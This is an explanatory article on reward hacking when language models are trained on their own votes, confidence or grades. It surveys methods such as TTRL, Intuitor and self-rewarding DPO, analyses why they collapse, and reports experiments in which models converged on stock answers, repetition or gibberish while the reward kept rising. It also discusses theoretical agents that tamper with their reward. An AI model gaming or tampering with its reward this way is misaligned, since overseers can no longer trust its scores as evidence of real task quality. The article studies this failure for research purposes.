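# Reward hacking when a language model supplies its own reward

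## What does it mean for a model to supply its own reward?

Reward hacking happens when training raises a model's score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure, and sometimes while lowering it. One form occurs when a large language model is trained on a self-supplied reward, a score that comes from the model itself. Developers compute this score from the model's answers, its confidence in them, or the grades it gives them. Since 2024, many research groups have used self-supplied rewards to try to improve models at mathematics, programming and conversation. Some runs went well, but in others the score kept rising while the answers got worse. In extreme cases, the model gave the same answer to every question.

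### How a reward changes a model

A language model takes a text prompt and writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and samples one, so the same prompt can lead to many different responses. Researchers call the model a policy when they view it as a probability distribution over responses, and they write π(y | x) for the probability of response y to prompt x. A reward r(x, y) is a numerical grade for that response.

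In policy-gradient training, the training program samples several responses to a prompt, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters so that responses with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. It then repeats this with more prompts. The procedure is the same wherever the scores come from, so a developer can replace one reward with another without changing the rest.

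For open-ended requests, reward usually comes from human opinion. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) describes the standard method. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, which makes a preference pair. Developers then train a reward model, a separate network that scores each response, to predict these choices. They commonly assume that the probability of people preferring response y₁ to response y₂ for a prompt x depends only on the difference in scores, r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂). A difference of 0 means even odds, and a difference of 2 means about an 88% chance that people prefer y₁.

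A reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what its makers fitted it to. Developers therefore keep a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before reward training, and charge the policy for moving away from it. Training maximises

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they separate; β sets the price. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for this KL penalty: it holds the policy in the region where the reward model is accurate, and it keeps the policy from collapsing onto single high-reward answers.

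Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, does away with the separate reward model. The objective above has a known best solution, in which each response's probability under the reference policy is multiplied by exp(r / β) and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

The last term cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. DPO can therefore train the policy directly on preference pairs, by increasing the log-ratio of the better response relative to that of the worse one. As a by-product, the trained policy contains a reward function.

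### Four kinds of self-supplied reward

The simplest self-supplied reward is a vote. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, sample 64 responses to a problem, extract the final answer from each, and treat the most common answer as if it were correct:

r(x, y) = 1 if the answer in y is the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that 30 of the 64 responses end in "12", 20 end in "15", and the other 14 are scattered. The 30 receive a reward of 1. If the right answer is 15, this majority-vote reward has graded 50 of the 64 responses wrongly, and the training program cannot detect the mistake. The method also needs answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits a mathematics problem much better than an essay.

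A certainty reward needs no vote, because it reads the policy's confidence off its token probabilities. The best-known version is self-certainty, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used as the only reward in a method they named Intuitor:

r(x, y) = average, over the tokens of y, of KL(U ‖ π(· | x, earlier tokens))

Here U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. When the policy is very uncertain about the next token, its distribution is close to U and the reward is close to 0. With a toy vocabulary of two tokens, a 90/10 split scores 0.51 and a 99/1 split scores 1.61, and the reward has no upper limit. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists several similar rewards, including negative entropy (entropy measures how spread out the probabilities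 are), the probability of the whole response, and the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. All of these rewards rest on the assumption that confident responses are more often correct.

A self-judge evaluates responses in words or scores. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the policy scores its own candidate responses using a five-point marking scheme in its prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses then form a preference pair for DPO. This works for any request that can be put in words, including those with no single right answer.

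The remaining kind uses the reward hidden inside a DPO-trained model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, start from a model that has already been through one round of DPO on human preferences, and score its new responses with

r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)].

With β at 0.1, a response whose probability tripled during DPO scores about 0.11, and one whose probability halved scores about −0.07. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses become a new preference pair for another round of DPO. Chen and colleagues call this implicit reward an imperfect proxy for human preferences, and their data support this. In the first round, the winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones, while the human-preference dataset they used for comparison had almost no such difference. They had to subtract a penalty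 for length, and they also mixed human preference pairs back into the training data.

### Why do without labels?

The most obvious reason to have a model supply its own reward is cost. Zhao and colleagues point out that preference data require many hours of human annotation, that mathematics training needs experts to supply solutions, and that programming needs test suites and somewhere to run the code. These expenses recur with each new subject. *TTRL* starts from the same concern and also aims to train a model on the questions it meets after release, for which nobody has yet written answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that new or specialised fields may have no labelled data and no reliable checking program.

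The other motive is longer-term. When a model matches or surpasses the experts in a field, He and colleagues argue, people can no longer provide reliable labels at any price. A self-supplied reward appears to avoid that limit because nobody has to know the answer.

Early results gave the idea some support. Zhao and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters on 7,500 mathematics problems. Its score on the MATH500 test rose from 54.4% to 61.2% with the certainty reward, and to 63.6% when the reward came from the answer key. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test unrelated to the training problems, it scored 15.3% with the certainty reward and 8.5% with the answer-key reward. These are small models and short runs, and *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* (2026) focuses on whether training on average self-certainty leads to sustained improvement. *On the Reliability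 of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels* notes that the field still has no formal framework for determining when a model's self-generated labels are reliable.

### Reward hacking and the external anchor

Any reward that a computer can calculate is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that people want. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the gap with a boat-racing game. The designers used the score as a proxy for winning, but a trained agent got a high score by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race.

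In the same paper, Everitt and colleagues prove that with no restriction on how rewards can go wrong, every policy has a worst case at least half as bad as the worst policy's. For any world in which an agent observes certain rewards, one can construct a mirror world where the true rewards are reversed (0.9 becomes 0.1) and the distortion changes to match, so the agent observes exactly the same rewards. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart from its experience, and a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. The theorem allows any distortion, which is more pessimistic than practice warrants, but it shows that optimising an observed reward is sensible only given some assumption about how that reward relates to the true one, or some further source of information.

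Self-supplied rewards usually depend on the assumption that popular or confident answers tend to be right. A policy can earn a high reward while making this assumption false. If it answers "0" to every mathematics problem, all its samples agree and the majority-vote reward is always 1. If it writes the same sentence each time with near-total confidence, a certainty reward is also very high. A policy that earns the top proxy reward without doing the task is a degenerate solution.

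An external anchor is information from outside the policy that enters the reward or the training data and that the policy cannot change. Examples include a fixed set of human preference pairs, an answer key, and the results of running the policy's code against tests it cannot tamper with. The test results count because the policy writes the code but does not control how the computer runs it. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of reward methods, adds fixed rules, knowledge bases such as Wikipedia, and separately trained judge models. An anchor does not require labels written for the purpose. He et al. describe methods that hide part of an ordinary text and reward the policy for predicting it, so the prediction is checked against the text itself.

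The KL penalty falls outside this definition. It limits how far the policy can drift from an earlier copy of the same model, but that copy holds no information the model did not already have. Human data used only before the self-supplied reward takes over is a borderline case, because its influence remains in the model's parameters but further training can overwrite it. Chen and colleagues reintroduced their human pairs to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned in the first round of DPO.

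### A proxy that moves with the policy

In ordinary training from human feedback, developers fit the reward model once and then freeze it. The policy may learn to exploit the reward model's faults, but those faults don't change. When a model supplies its own reward, the reward formula includes the policy π, so each update to the policy also changes the reward, and an error in the policy becomes an error in the signal that trains it.

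In the earlier example, "12" received 30 votes and "15" received 20. Training raises the probability of "12", the wrong answer, so the next vote might split 38 to 15. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this cycle, in which a false but popular answer earns reward and its share of the vote grows each round. How often this happens depends on how often the majority starts out wrong. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that this is a real danger on complex reasoning tasks, because a majority can reflect a systematic bias in the model. Drawing more samples does not correct such a bias, because it only measures the model's wrong preference more precisely.

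Methods differ in how often the reward changes as the model trains. Zuo et al. count new votes throughout training, and Zhao et al. measure the current policy's confidence. Yuan et al. and Chen et al. train in rounds, with the model from the previous round grading the responses, so the reward changes only when a round ends. In Chen et al.'s method, the reference policy also moves up by one model each round, so both policies in the log-ratio change.

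Supporters think the main advantage of a self-supplied reward is that it changes as the model trains. Yuan and colleagues object to frozen reward models because such models cannot improve during training, and Zuo and colleagues expect a policy that gets better at mathematics to produce better votes. Their reasoning is sound but incomplete, because the same feedback compounds mistakes as well as correct tendencies. The reward has no outside reference, so its value is the same in either case.

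### The delusion box and reward tampering

Theorists worried about agents that could influence their own reward well before language models could grade anything. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a "delusion box", a device that sits between an agent and its environment and rewrites what the agent observes, according to a program that the agent supplies. They considered idealised agents with unlimited computing power and concluded that one that maximises reward would program the box to output the maximum reward of 1 for ever. By comparing expected values, they argued that an agent expecting an average reward of r̄ without the box would use it at the latest when its estimate of the probability that the box exists passes 1 / (2 − r̄), which is two-thirds for r̄ = 0.5.

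Another of Ring and Orseau's agents fairly closely resembles a language model trained on a certainty reward. It gains utility by predicting its next observation correctly, so it programs the box to produce a predictable sequence, which hides the less predictable real world. Of the four learning agents they compared, only the one that seeks new knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing from a signal it wrote itself.

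*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) defines reward tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the process that produces its reward, either on the reward function itself or on the information that the function receives. The paper distinguishes this from "gaming", where the agent exploits a badly chosen reward function without changing it. In its example, designers want an agent in a small grid world to gather diamonds and leave rocks alone, but the agent can step on tiles that switch the reward for each object between −1 and +1. A standard reward-maximiser does best by setting both rewards to +1 and collecting everything. One proposed remedy is "uninfluenceable" learning, in which the agent's actions do not change the expected result of the process that learns the reward function. An external anchor applies a similar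 principle to the part of the reward or training data that it supplies.

Self-rewarding language models fit neither of these categories neatly. The agents described by Ring and Orseau and by Everitt and colleagues gain control of something their designers meant to keep independent, and they need enough understanding of their surroundings to do so. With a self-supplied reward, the designers deliberately connect the policy to the reward, and the connection operates from the first training step in a model of any size. The policy needs no plan and no knowledge that a reward exists, because a routine update that makes a common answer more common also changes the reward.

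## Why can a self-supplied reward be maximised without being right?

A majority-vote reward depends only on whether a policy's answers agree, so a policy that gives the same answer to every mathematics problem, such as "0", earns the full reward whether or not that answer is correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) base their explanation of reward hacking on this point in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*

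Many policies that give wrong answers also earn the maximum reward. With enough samples, the average majority-vote reward on a problem is the probability of the policy's most likely answer, so it equals 1 whenever the policy always gives the same answer to that problem. If a problem has 1,000 possible answers, there are 1,000 ways to earn the full reward, and only one of them is right. Giving the same answer to every problem may be the easiest to learn, because the policy can ignore the question.

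Once a policy gives the same answer every time, the reward no longer changes it, whether or not the answer is right. Training favours responses with above-average rewards, and when every response earns 1, none is above average.

A policy can also maximise certainty rewards without being right. Negative entropy has a maximum of 0, which it reaches when the policy gives one token a probability of 1 at every step. Such a policy always writes the same text for a given prompt and gets the full reward whatever that text contains. Self-certainty keeps growing as the policy approaches zero entropy.

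So far this only shows that bad policies can earn the top reward. A perfect policy earns it too, and a bad optimum would do no harm if training never reached it. Which policy training reaches depends on how each update changes the model's output probabilities.

### How an update changes the odds

He et al. analyse the majority-vote reward on a single problem. They use the solution behind DPO, which scales each reference probability by exp(r / β), with the current policy as the reference and the current vote as a fixed reward. Before normalisation, this multiplies the probability of each response with the majority answer (r = 1) by e^(1/β) and leaves the probabilities of all other responses (r = 0) unchanged.

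Let p be the total probability of the responses that end in the majority answer. If the update goes all the way to the solution, the new probability is

p_new = p · e^(1/β) / [p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p]

which is easier to read in terms of odds:

p_new / (1 − p_new) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Each full step therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Nothing in the formula depends on whether that answer is correct.

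When β = 1, the factor is about 2.72. If the policy gives "12" a probability of 0.40 and "15" a probability of 0.30, and spreads the remaining 0.30 over other answers, the odds of "12" start at 0.67 and rise to 1.81, 4.93 and 13.39.

| Full steps taken | Probability of "12" (also the average reward) | Probability of "15" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 |

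Three steps raise the reward from 0.40 to 0.93 whether the right answer is "12" or "15". Over those steps, accuracy rises from 40% to 93% if "12" is right, but falls from 30% to 3% if "15" is right.

### Does the probability have to reach 1?

A real update goes only part of the way to the full-step solution, so the example does not show where training ends. Two papers offer proofs that training ends with the model certain.

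*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes CoVo, a reward that compares the intermediate steps of different solutions, and analyses majority voting to motivate this alternative. According to its Proposition 1, if y* is the policy's most likely response to a prompt x, gradient ascent on the majority-vote reward drives the probability of y*, π(y* | x), to 1, and reward hacking follows if y* is wrong. The proposition assumes a very small KL penalty, which the proof leaves out, and a tabular policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible response. A real language model shares its parameters across responses and problems.

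The proof shows that the logarithm of π(y* | x) rises at every step and cannot exceed 0, then concludes that it converges to 0, which corresponds to a probability of 1. That conclusion does not follow, because a rising sequence with an upper bound must converge, but its limit may be below that bound. For example, the probabilities 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each gain half the previous one, rise at every step but converge to 0.60.

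The missing step can be supplied for a tabular policy. Write p for π(y* | x) and η for the learning rate. If the steps are small and the vote keeps picking y*, each update adds at least about η · p · (1 − p)² to log p. If p levelled off below 1, these gains would stay above some positive minimum and log p would eventually exceed 0, which is impossible. So p tends to 1, but slowly. Near the end, each halving of 1 − p makes the next gain about four times smaller, so 1 − p shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of steps.

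He and colleagues make a stronger claim in their Theorem 1, that p converges to 1 geometrically, with the error 1 − p shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per iteration. In the limit, the policy always gives the first majority answer, but its reasoning can still vary because the responses that end in that answer keep the same relative proportions as before training.

The theorem assumes that the vote always picks the same answer and that p grows at every iteration. The sequence that stalls at 0.60 shows that growth alone does not guarantee a limit of 1. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition, that each update covers some minimum share of the distance to the full-step solution. The limit of 1 does follow from this condition, although one inequality in the proof is reversed. With β = 1 and full steps, that inequality implies that each step leaves at most 37% of the previous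 error. In the worked example, the first step reduces the error from 0.60 to 0.36, which leaves 59%. Later steps shrink it faster, leaving 47% and then 41%, so it still vanishes.

The rate e^(−1/β) therefore applies only to full steps, and only once p is close to 1. With β = 1 and steps that cover half the distance, each step eventually shrinks the error to 68% of its previous value instead of 37%. Plain gradient ascent on a tabular policy does not meet the minimum-share condition, because its steps shrink faster than the remaining distance.

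He and colleagues also tested the theorem by training on four mathematics problems, one at a time, with 1,024 samples per vote. The most common answer started with 7% to 15% of the samples, well short of a majority. Its share grew at each of the first ten steps on all four problems, and by step 50 it was between 98.5% and 99.8%. Between steps 20 and 50, the remaining gap to 100% shrank by a factor of 11 to 44, which looks closer to geometric decline than to the slow approach of plain gradient ascent. Practical training programs rescale their gradients, which may explain the difference. The theorem's rate is still a poor forecast, because He and colleagues' default settings have no KL penalty (β = 0), and a full step would then reach certainty in a single update.

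### How stable is the vote?

The assumption that the vote always picks the same answer is reasonable with 1,024 samples. He et al. saw no change of winner in 200 iterations. They argue that even 8 samples, their usual number, keep the vote reasonably stable, but this depends on how close the leading answers are. In the worked example, where "12" has a probability of 0.40 and "15" has 0.30, "15" gets more votes than "12" in about 29% of 8-sample votes and about 15% of 64-sample votes. With 1,024 samples, this happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 votes.

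With few samples, the model's second most likely answer sometimes wins the vote and is rewarded, and a run of such votes early in training could make it the most likely answer permanently. Training still tends to favour the answer that was most likely at the start. The theorem describes this tendency well, but it does not guarantee the result on any one problem.

### Do certainty rewards behave the same way?

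He and colleagues extend the argument to certainty rewards in what they call a proof sketch, which relies on the claim that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. A full step multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by exp(Δr / β), where Δr is the difference in their rewards, so the ratio shifts further in favour of the more probable response. The claim holds when the reward is the probability of the whole response. He and colleagues acknowledge that it does not hold for self-certainty, which measures how peaked each next-token distribution is and ignores the probability of the token the policy picked.

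The same objection applies to token-level entropy, which the sketch includes. Suppose a policy begins its response with "First" 90% of the time and "Well" 10% of the time. After "First" it splits 60/40 between two continuations, and after "Well" it always continues the same way. The most likely response begins with "First" and has a probability of 0.54. The response that begins with "Well" has a probability of only 0.10, but it earns a higher reward because its average entropy is lower. An entropy reward can therefore promote text that the policy rarely wrote at first, if that text is predictable once begun. Training still makes the policy more certain, but not necessarily of the responses that were originally most likely.

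### What does the KL penalty change?

How well the KL penalty prevents this depends on whether the reference policy stays fixed and on the size of β. The worked example can illustrate both, though its figures are arithmetic, not experimental results.

Suppose the reference is always the starting policy, which gives "12" a probability of 0.40, and "12" is still the rewarded answer. With β = 1, the best solution is the one reached after a single full step, so the probability stays at 0.64 however long training continues. Raising it further would add more to the KL penalty than to the average reward. At complete certainty, the penalty would be ln(1 / 0.40) = 0.92, but the average reward would be only 0.60 higher than at the start.

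If the current policy becomes the new reference after each step, the penalty applies only to the latest change, not to the total distance from the original policy. The probability then rises from 0.64 to 0.83 to 0.93 and continues towards 1. Theorem 1 covers this case, since He and colleagues' derivation replaces the reference with the current policy at every iteration. The theorem's limit does not carry over to training with a fixed reference and a substantial β.

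In practice β is often tiny. Shafayat and colleagues set it to 0.001, and Zhang and colleagues started at 0.0001 when they trained with their own reward. At 0.001, complete certainty about "12" adds a penalty of 0.0009 and raises the reward by 0.60. Always giving a stock answer that the reference policy gives once in a million responses would add a penalty of only about 0.014 and raise the reward by nearly 1. To keep the probability of "12" below 0.90, β would have to be above about 0.38, hundreds of times larger than 0.001.

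This arithmetic may also explain why a KL penalty with β = 0.005 delayed collapse by only about 40 steps when He and colleagues added it to majority-vote training. They attribute the result to the reward and the penalty pulling in opposite directions, which makes training oscillate. A simpler explanation is that the penalty was too weak to matter. However, a larger β would also hold back correct answers, because the penalty works the same way on right and wrong ones. With β = 1 and a fixed reference, the policy stops at 0.64 even when "12" is correct.

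A fixed reference gives less protection with some certainty rewards, because the reward changes as the policy does. Take the average log-probability per token as the reward, and suppose that all responses have the same length L. He and colleagues' formula for a full step then becomes

π_new ∝ π_ref · π^(1/(βL))

If training starts from the reference policy, each step produces that policy raised to some power and rescaled. If βL = 2, the powers are 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and they approach 2, so the sharpening levels off. If βL = 0.5, the powers are 3, 7 and 15, and they keep growing until the reference policy's most likely response has all the probability. A 500-token response with β = 0.001 gives βL = 0.5.

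### When does sharpening help?

Sharpening moves probability towards responses that the policy already prefers. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) uses the term for self-improvement in general. In its account, the model rates its own responses, and training concentrates probability on those with high ratings. A single sample then comes closer in quality to the best of many samples drawn without this training. The benefit depends on the model being better at recognising good responses than at producing them.

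Majority voting fits this account well. If the vote picks the right answer more often than a single sample does, training on the vote can raise the accuracy of single samples towards that of the vote. Under the assumptions of Theorem 1, with each problem treated separately, the accuracy of a fully sharpened policy equals the share of problems on which the majority answer was right before training.

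Suppose that on six of ten problems the right answer is the model's most likely answer, with a probability of 0.5. On the other four, a wrong answer is the most likely and the right one has a probability of 0.2. Complete sharpening, after which the model always gives its most likely answer, raises the average accuracy of a single sample from 38% to 60%, even though accuracy on those four problems falls from 20% to zero. Now suppose the right answer is the most likely on only three problems, again with a probability of 0.5, and has a probability of 0.3 on the other seven, where a wrong answer is the most likely. Sharpening then lowers average accuracy from 36% to 30%.

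He and colleagues looked for this pattern by training a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a certainty reward. They recorded the answer the model gave when it always chose the most likely next token. On 22 of the problems, training made the model more confident without changing whether that answer was right. On the other three, two answers went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. For the two that improved, the response with the highest reward was usually correct during training, even though the model's initial answer was wrong. Choosing the most likely token at each step does not always produce the response with the highest reward, so a few reversals are compatible with sharpening.

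The theory for separate problems explains why a reward can rise while particular answers get worse, but it does not predict a general collapse. If the first votes were right on 60% of problems and the winners never changed, accuracy would level off at 60%. Accuracy can fall far below that level only if correct answers that started in the lead lose it. This cannot happen with separate tabular policies when the votes are reliable. But a language model uses the same parameters for every problem, so rewarding an answer to one problem can change its answers to the others.

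## What happens when a model is trained to agree with itself?

Over a long training run, rewarding agreement can make a model fail at problems it used to solve. Shafayat and colleagues applied the majority-vote reward to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. At first it improved about as much as a copy trained on the true answers. But on one set of problems, it later stopped solving anything and gave "1" as its final answer to every question.

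### Early gains, then collapse

For each prompt, the training program sampled 32 responses, took a vote, and compared each response's reward with the average reward of the other 31. If 20 responses agreed, each had a weight of +0.39 in the update, and each of the other 12 had a weight of −0.65.

Shafayat and colleagues ran this training separately on three sets of problems. The first, MATH-12K, has about 12,000 competition problems. The second contains questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) from 1983 to 2023. The third, DAPO, has roughly 17,000 problems, which they consider harder than those in MATH-12K. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME and on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), averaging accuracy over 32 responses per problem.

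On MATH-12K, training on votes raised test accuracy about as much as training on the true answers. On the old AIME questions, it did as well or better over ten epochs (passes through the data). On DAPO, it did about as well at first, but test accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed on all three tests, while the copy trained on true answers kept improving. Results were similar for Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model with different initial training. Its training was stable on MATH-12K, gave mixed results on the AIME questions and collapsed on DAPO.

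As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy both jumped. Anyone watching only the reward would have thought the run was succeeding. The jump in KL divergence is a useful warning sign because measuring it requires no labels. The KL penalty did little to restrain the policy, though, because its weight was only 0.001.

A later version of the paper adds experiments on synthetic reasoning tasks. It reports that early training improved the model's votes as well as its individual answers, so each stage supplied better labels for the next. It still reports that prolonged training ends in collapse.

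### What a collapsed model writes

After 1,200 steps on DAPO, the model answered a question about perfect squares with the word "espionage", a dash and the final answer 1. Its response to another problem began with "drained", gave the final answer 1 and ended with "Zac MemoryStream". Before training, it had attempted proper solutions to both problems, partly by writing Python code.

The sharpening theorem does not predict this kind of text. Under its assumptions, the responses that end in the winning answer keep their relative proportions, so a model that settled on "1" would still write the sort of reasoning that used to lead to "1". The nonsense probably appears because the reward depends only on the final answer. Once the policy answers "1" to everything, the text before the answer no longer affects the reward, and only the weak KL penalty discourages nonsense. This would also explain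 why the entropy of the model's output rose sharply during the collapse, even though the reward favours agreement, since the words around the fixed answer had become almost random.

A model trained to agree with itself sometimes still reasons correctly when its final answer is wrong. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) includes two responses from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. One correctly works out that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and the other derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel. Both then give 0 as the final answer, and both earn the full reward because all the other responses to the same problem also end in 0. An accuracy test would mark both responses wrong, even though the model could still solve the problems. Two examples don't show how common this is, but they do show that a fall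 in measured accuracy doesn't prove a model has lost the underlying skill.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

The simplest remedy that Shafayat and colleagues tried was to stop training early. They set aside 1% of DAPO with its true answers and used it to find the step at which accuracy peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so a small labelled sample was enough to choose a good stopping point. The labels come from outside the model, but they are not an external anchor because they are not used in the reward or the training data. With early stopping, the model keeps only the gains it has made by that point.

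Another remedy was to hold the votes fixed. Shafayat and colleagues had the untrained model vote on every problem, stored the winning answers and trained against those. A policy that always answers "1" then earns a reward only on problems whose stored answer is 1. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as with live votes. The later version found that votes improve during training, but if better votes were an important source of progress, live voting should have beaten the stored answers. Shafayat and colleagues conclude that updating the labels may not always bring much benefit.

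They also trained a model on only the easiest third of DAPO. They selected these problems either by how often the untrained model answered correctly or by how large a share of its responses agreed. Only the first method requires true answers. With either selection, the model did not collapse in three passes through the problems, and its test accuracy was close to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with true answers. Qwen3-14B-Base also avoided collapse on these problems.

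A model gains less by giving a stock answer when the problems are easy. If 90% of its responses to a problem already agree, giving the same answer every time can raise the average reward by at most 0.10. If the most common answer has only a 25% share, doing so can raise it by up to 0.75. In the easy runs, the reward quickly came close to 1 and then settled at around 0.9, which left little to gain by cheating and little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still end in collapse. The easy runs made three passes through a third of the problems, which is only as much training as one pass through the full set.

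### Five rewards on the same model

A collapse in these runs could come from the majority-vote reward or from the training settings. To investigate both possibilities, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much smaller model, on DAPO. On AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, the model trained with the majority-vote reward initially matched or beat a copy trained on true answers. Its test accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising.

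They next tuned the training settings for five rewards, varying the randomness of sampling, the number of responses per prompt, the strength of the KL penalty and the mini-batch size (the number of examples used in each parameter update). Some of these settings greatly affected how long training stayed stable, especially the mini-batch size and the number of responses. But performance eventually declined under nearly all settings, and an extended run with the most stable ones still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four epochs.

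He et al. go beyond their evidence when they call eventual collapse inevitable. They saw it in "nearly all" settings, and most of their tuning experiments used one small model. But their results do make it unlikely that one badly chosen setting caused the collapses that Shafayat et al. saw.

With separately tuned settings, the five rewards failed in three ways.

| Reward | What it measures | What went wrong |
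|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement between final answers | Slow decline |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the next-token distribution from uniform | Slow decline |
| Probability | Product of the probabilities of all the tokens written | Very short responses |
| Average log-probability | Average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
| Negative token entropy | How concentrated the next-token probabilities are, on average | Repetition |

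The very short responses result from using a response's total probability as its reward. If every token has a probability of 0.99, a 100-token response has a total probability of 0.37, and a 500-token response has a total probability of 0.007. The policy is equally confident at each step, but the shorter response earns over fifty times the reward. A model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out the working it needs to solve a problem.

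Averaging the reward over tokens removes the penalty for length but rewards padding with predictable text. Suppose a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, so its negative-entropy reward is −0.50. If the policy then repeats a phrase for another 400 tokens with an average entropy of 0.01, the reward improves to −0.11, although the solution is no better. Average log-probability creates the same incentive, because a token in a repeated phrase usually has a probability close to 1.

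He et al. suggest that length normalisation, for example by using the average log-probability, would probably reduce the bias towards short responses. But average log-probability is one of the five rewards they tested, and it led to repetition, so their suggested correction may replace overly short responses with repetitive ones.

The slow decline under majority voting also fits its formula. The vote ignores individual tokens, so shortening or repetition can't raise the reward unless it changes the final answer. Self-certainty's slower decline is harder to relate to its formula, which also averages over tokens. In the two-token example from earlier, where a 90/10 split scores 0.51 and a 99/1 split scores 1.61, a 100-token response at the lower score could raise its average to 1.39 by adding 400 tokens at the higher one. Padding should therefore raise the reward under self-certainty too. He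 et al. attribute the slower decline to the comparison with a uniform distribution, which they say makes self-certainty less aggressive than maximising probability directly. That may be right, but the comparison of five rewards does not isolate this cause.

Majority voting and self-certainty did not collapse within one epoch in this comparison, and the labels they favoured remained relatively accurate, so they are the safer choices for a short run. A longer run can still collapse, as happened with the 7-billion-parameter model on DAPO.

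### Training on one problem at a time

The comparison of five rewards tracks averages over thousands of problems, so it cannot show whether early progress comes from correcting mistakes or from strengthening answers the model already preferred. The 25 runs by He and colleagues address this question by training on one problem each for 100 epochs, with average log-probability as the reward and eight responses sampled at a time. Only three runs changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

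In the one run where the answer went from right to wrong, the response with the highest reward alternated between correct and incorrect, so the updates kept pushing the model in different directions until it settled on a wrong answer. The reward could help only if the most confident of the sampled responses was right most of the time.

In a further experiment, He and colleagues chose six problems on which the highest-reward response was usually wrong, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. They tested the copies on two problems outside the training data. The original model had answered both incorrectly, but the copies came to answer them correctly as training went on, even though the reward mostly reinforced mistakes on each copy's training problem.

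The two test problems were the same ones that had gone from wrong to right when He and colleagues trained on them directly, so a general increase in confidence was already likely to help. The experiment therefore shows that training on a wrong answer can improve other answers, but not how often it does. The result also makes early gains harder to interpret, because test scores can rise even when the training rewards are wrong.

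### Can the time of collapse predict how well a model will train?

Models differ greatly in how long they can train on their own votes. He et al. compared two base models, which had learned only to predict text, with two related models that had also trained on example responses. They measured reward accuracy, the share of responses for which the majority vote gives the same reward as the true answer would.

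Reward accuracy for the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B fell almost to zero by step 200, while DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from the same family, stayed above 80% throughout. The base model Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, and a version with further training improved for a time before it collapsed too. In both families, the base model started with higher entropy, meaning more varied output, but this did not protect it. The DeepSeek model is an exception to the claim that collapse is inevitable, at least over the length of this run.

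Based on these differences, He and colleagues propose using the "model collapse step" to choose a base model for ordinary reward training with true answers. The developer trains each candidate on majority votes and records the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. A later collapse is supposed to indicate a better candidate.

The 1% threshold for reward accuracy marks a very advanced stage of collapse. Suppose five of eight responses give the same wrong answer and the other three give different wrong answers. The vote wrongly rewards the five but correctly gives the other three nothing, so reward accuracy is 37.5%. An average below 1% across many problems normally means almost all responses to each problem agree on a wrong answer.

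He and colleagues tested the measure on seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Models that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 when they were trained on DAPO with the true answers. The collapse step tracked these gains at least as well as a common alternative, the difference between a model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt and in 256 attempts. That alternative is unsuitable for multiple-choice questions, because 256 guesses will almost always include the right option.

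The collapse test takes less compute than full training. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, the seven runs used 662 steps in total and about 1.19 billion tokens, while training all seven models on the true answers used 6.66 billion tokens. The models' order stayed fairly stable when the settings changed.

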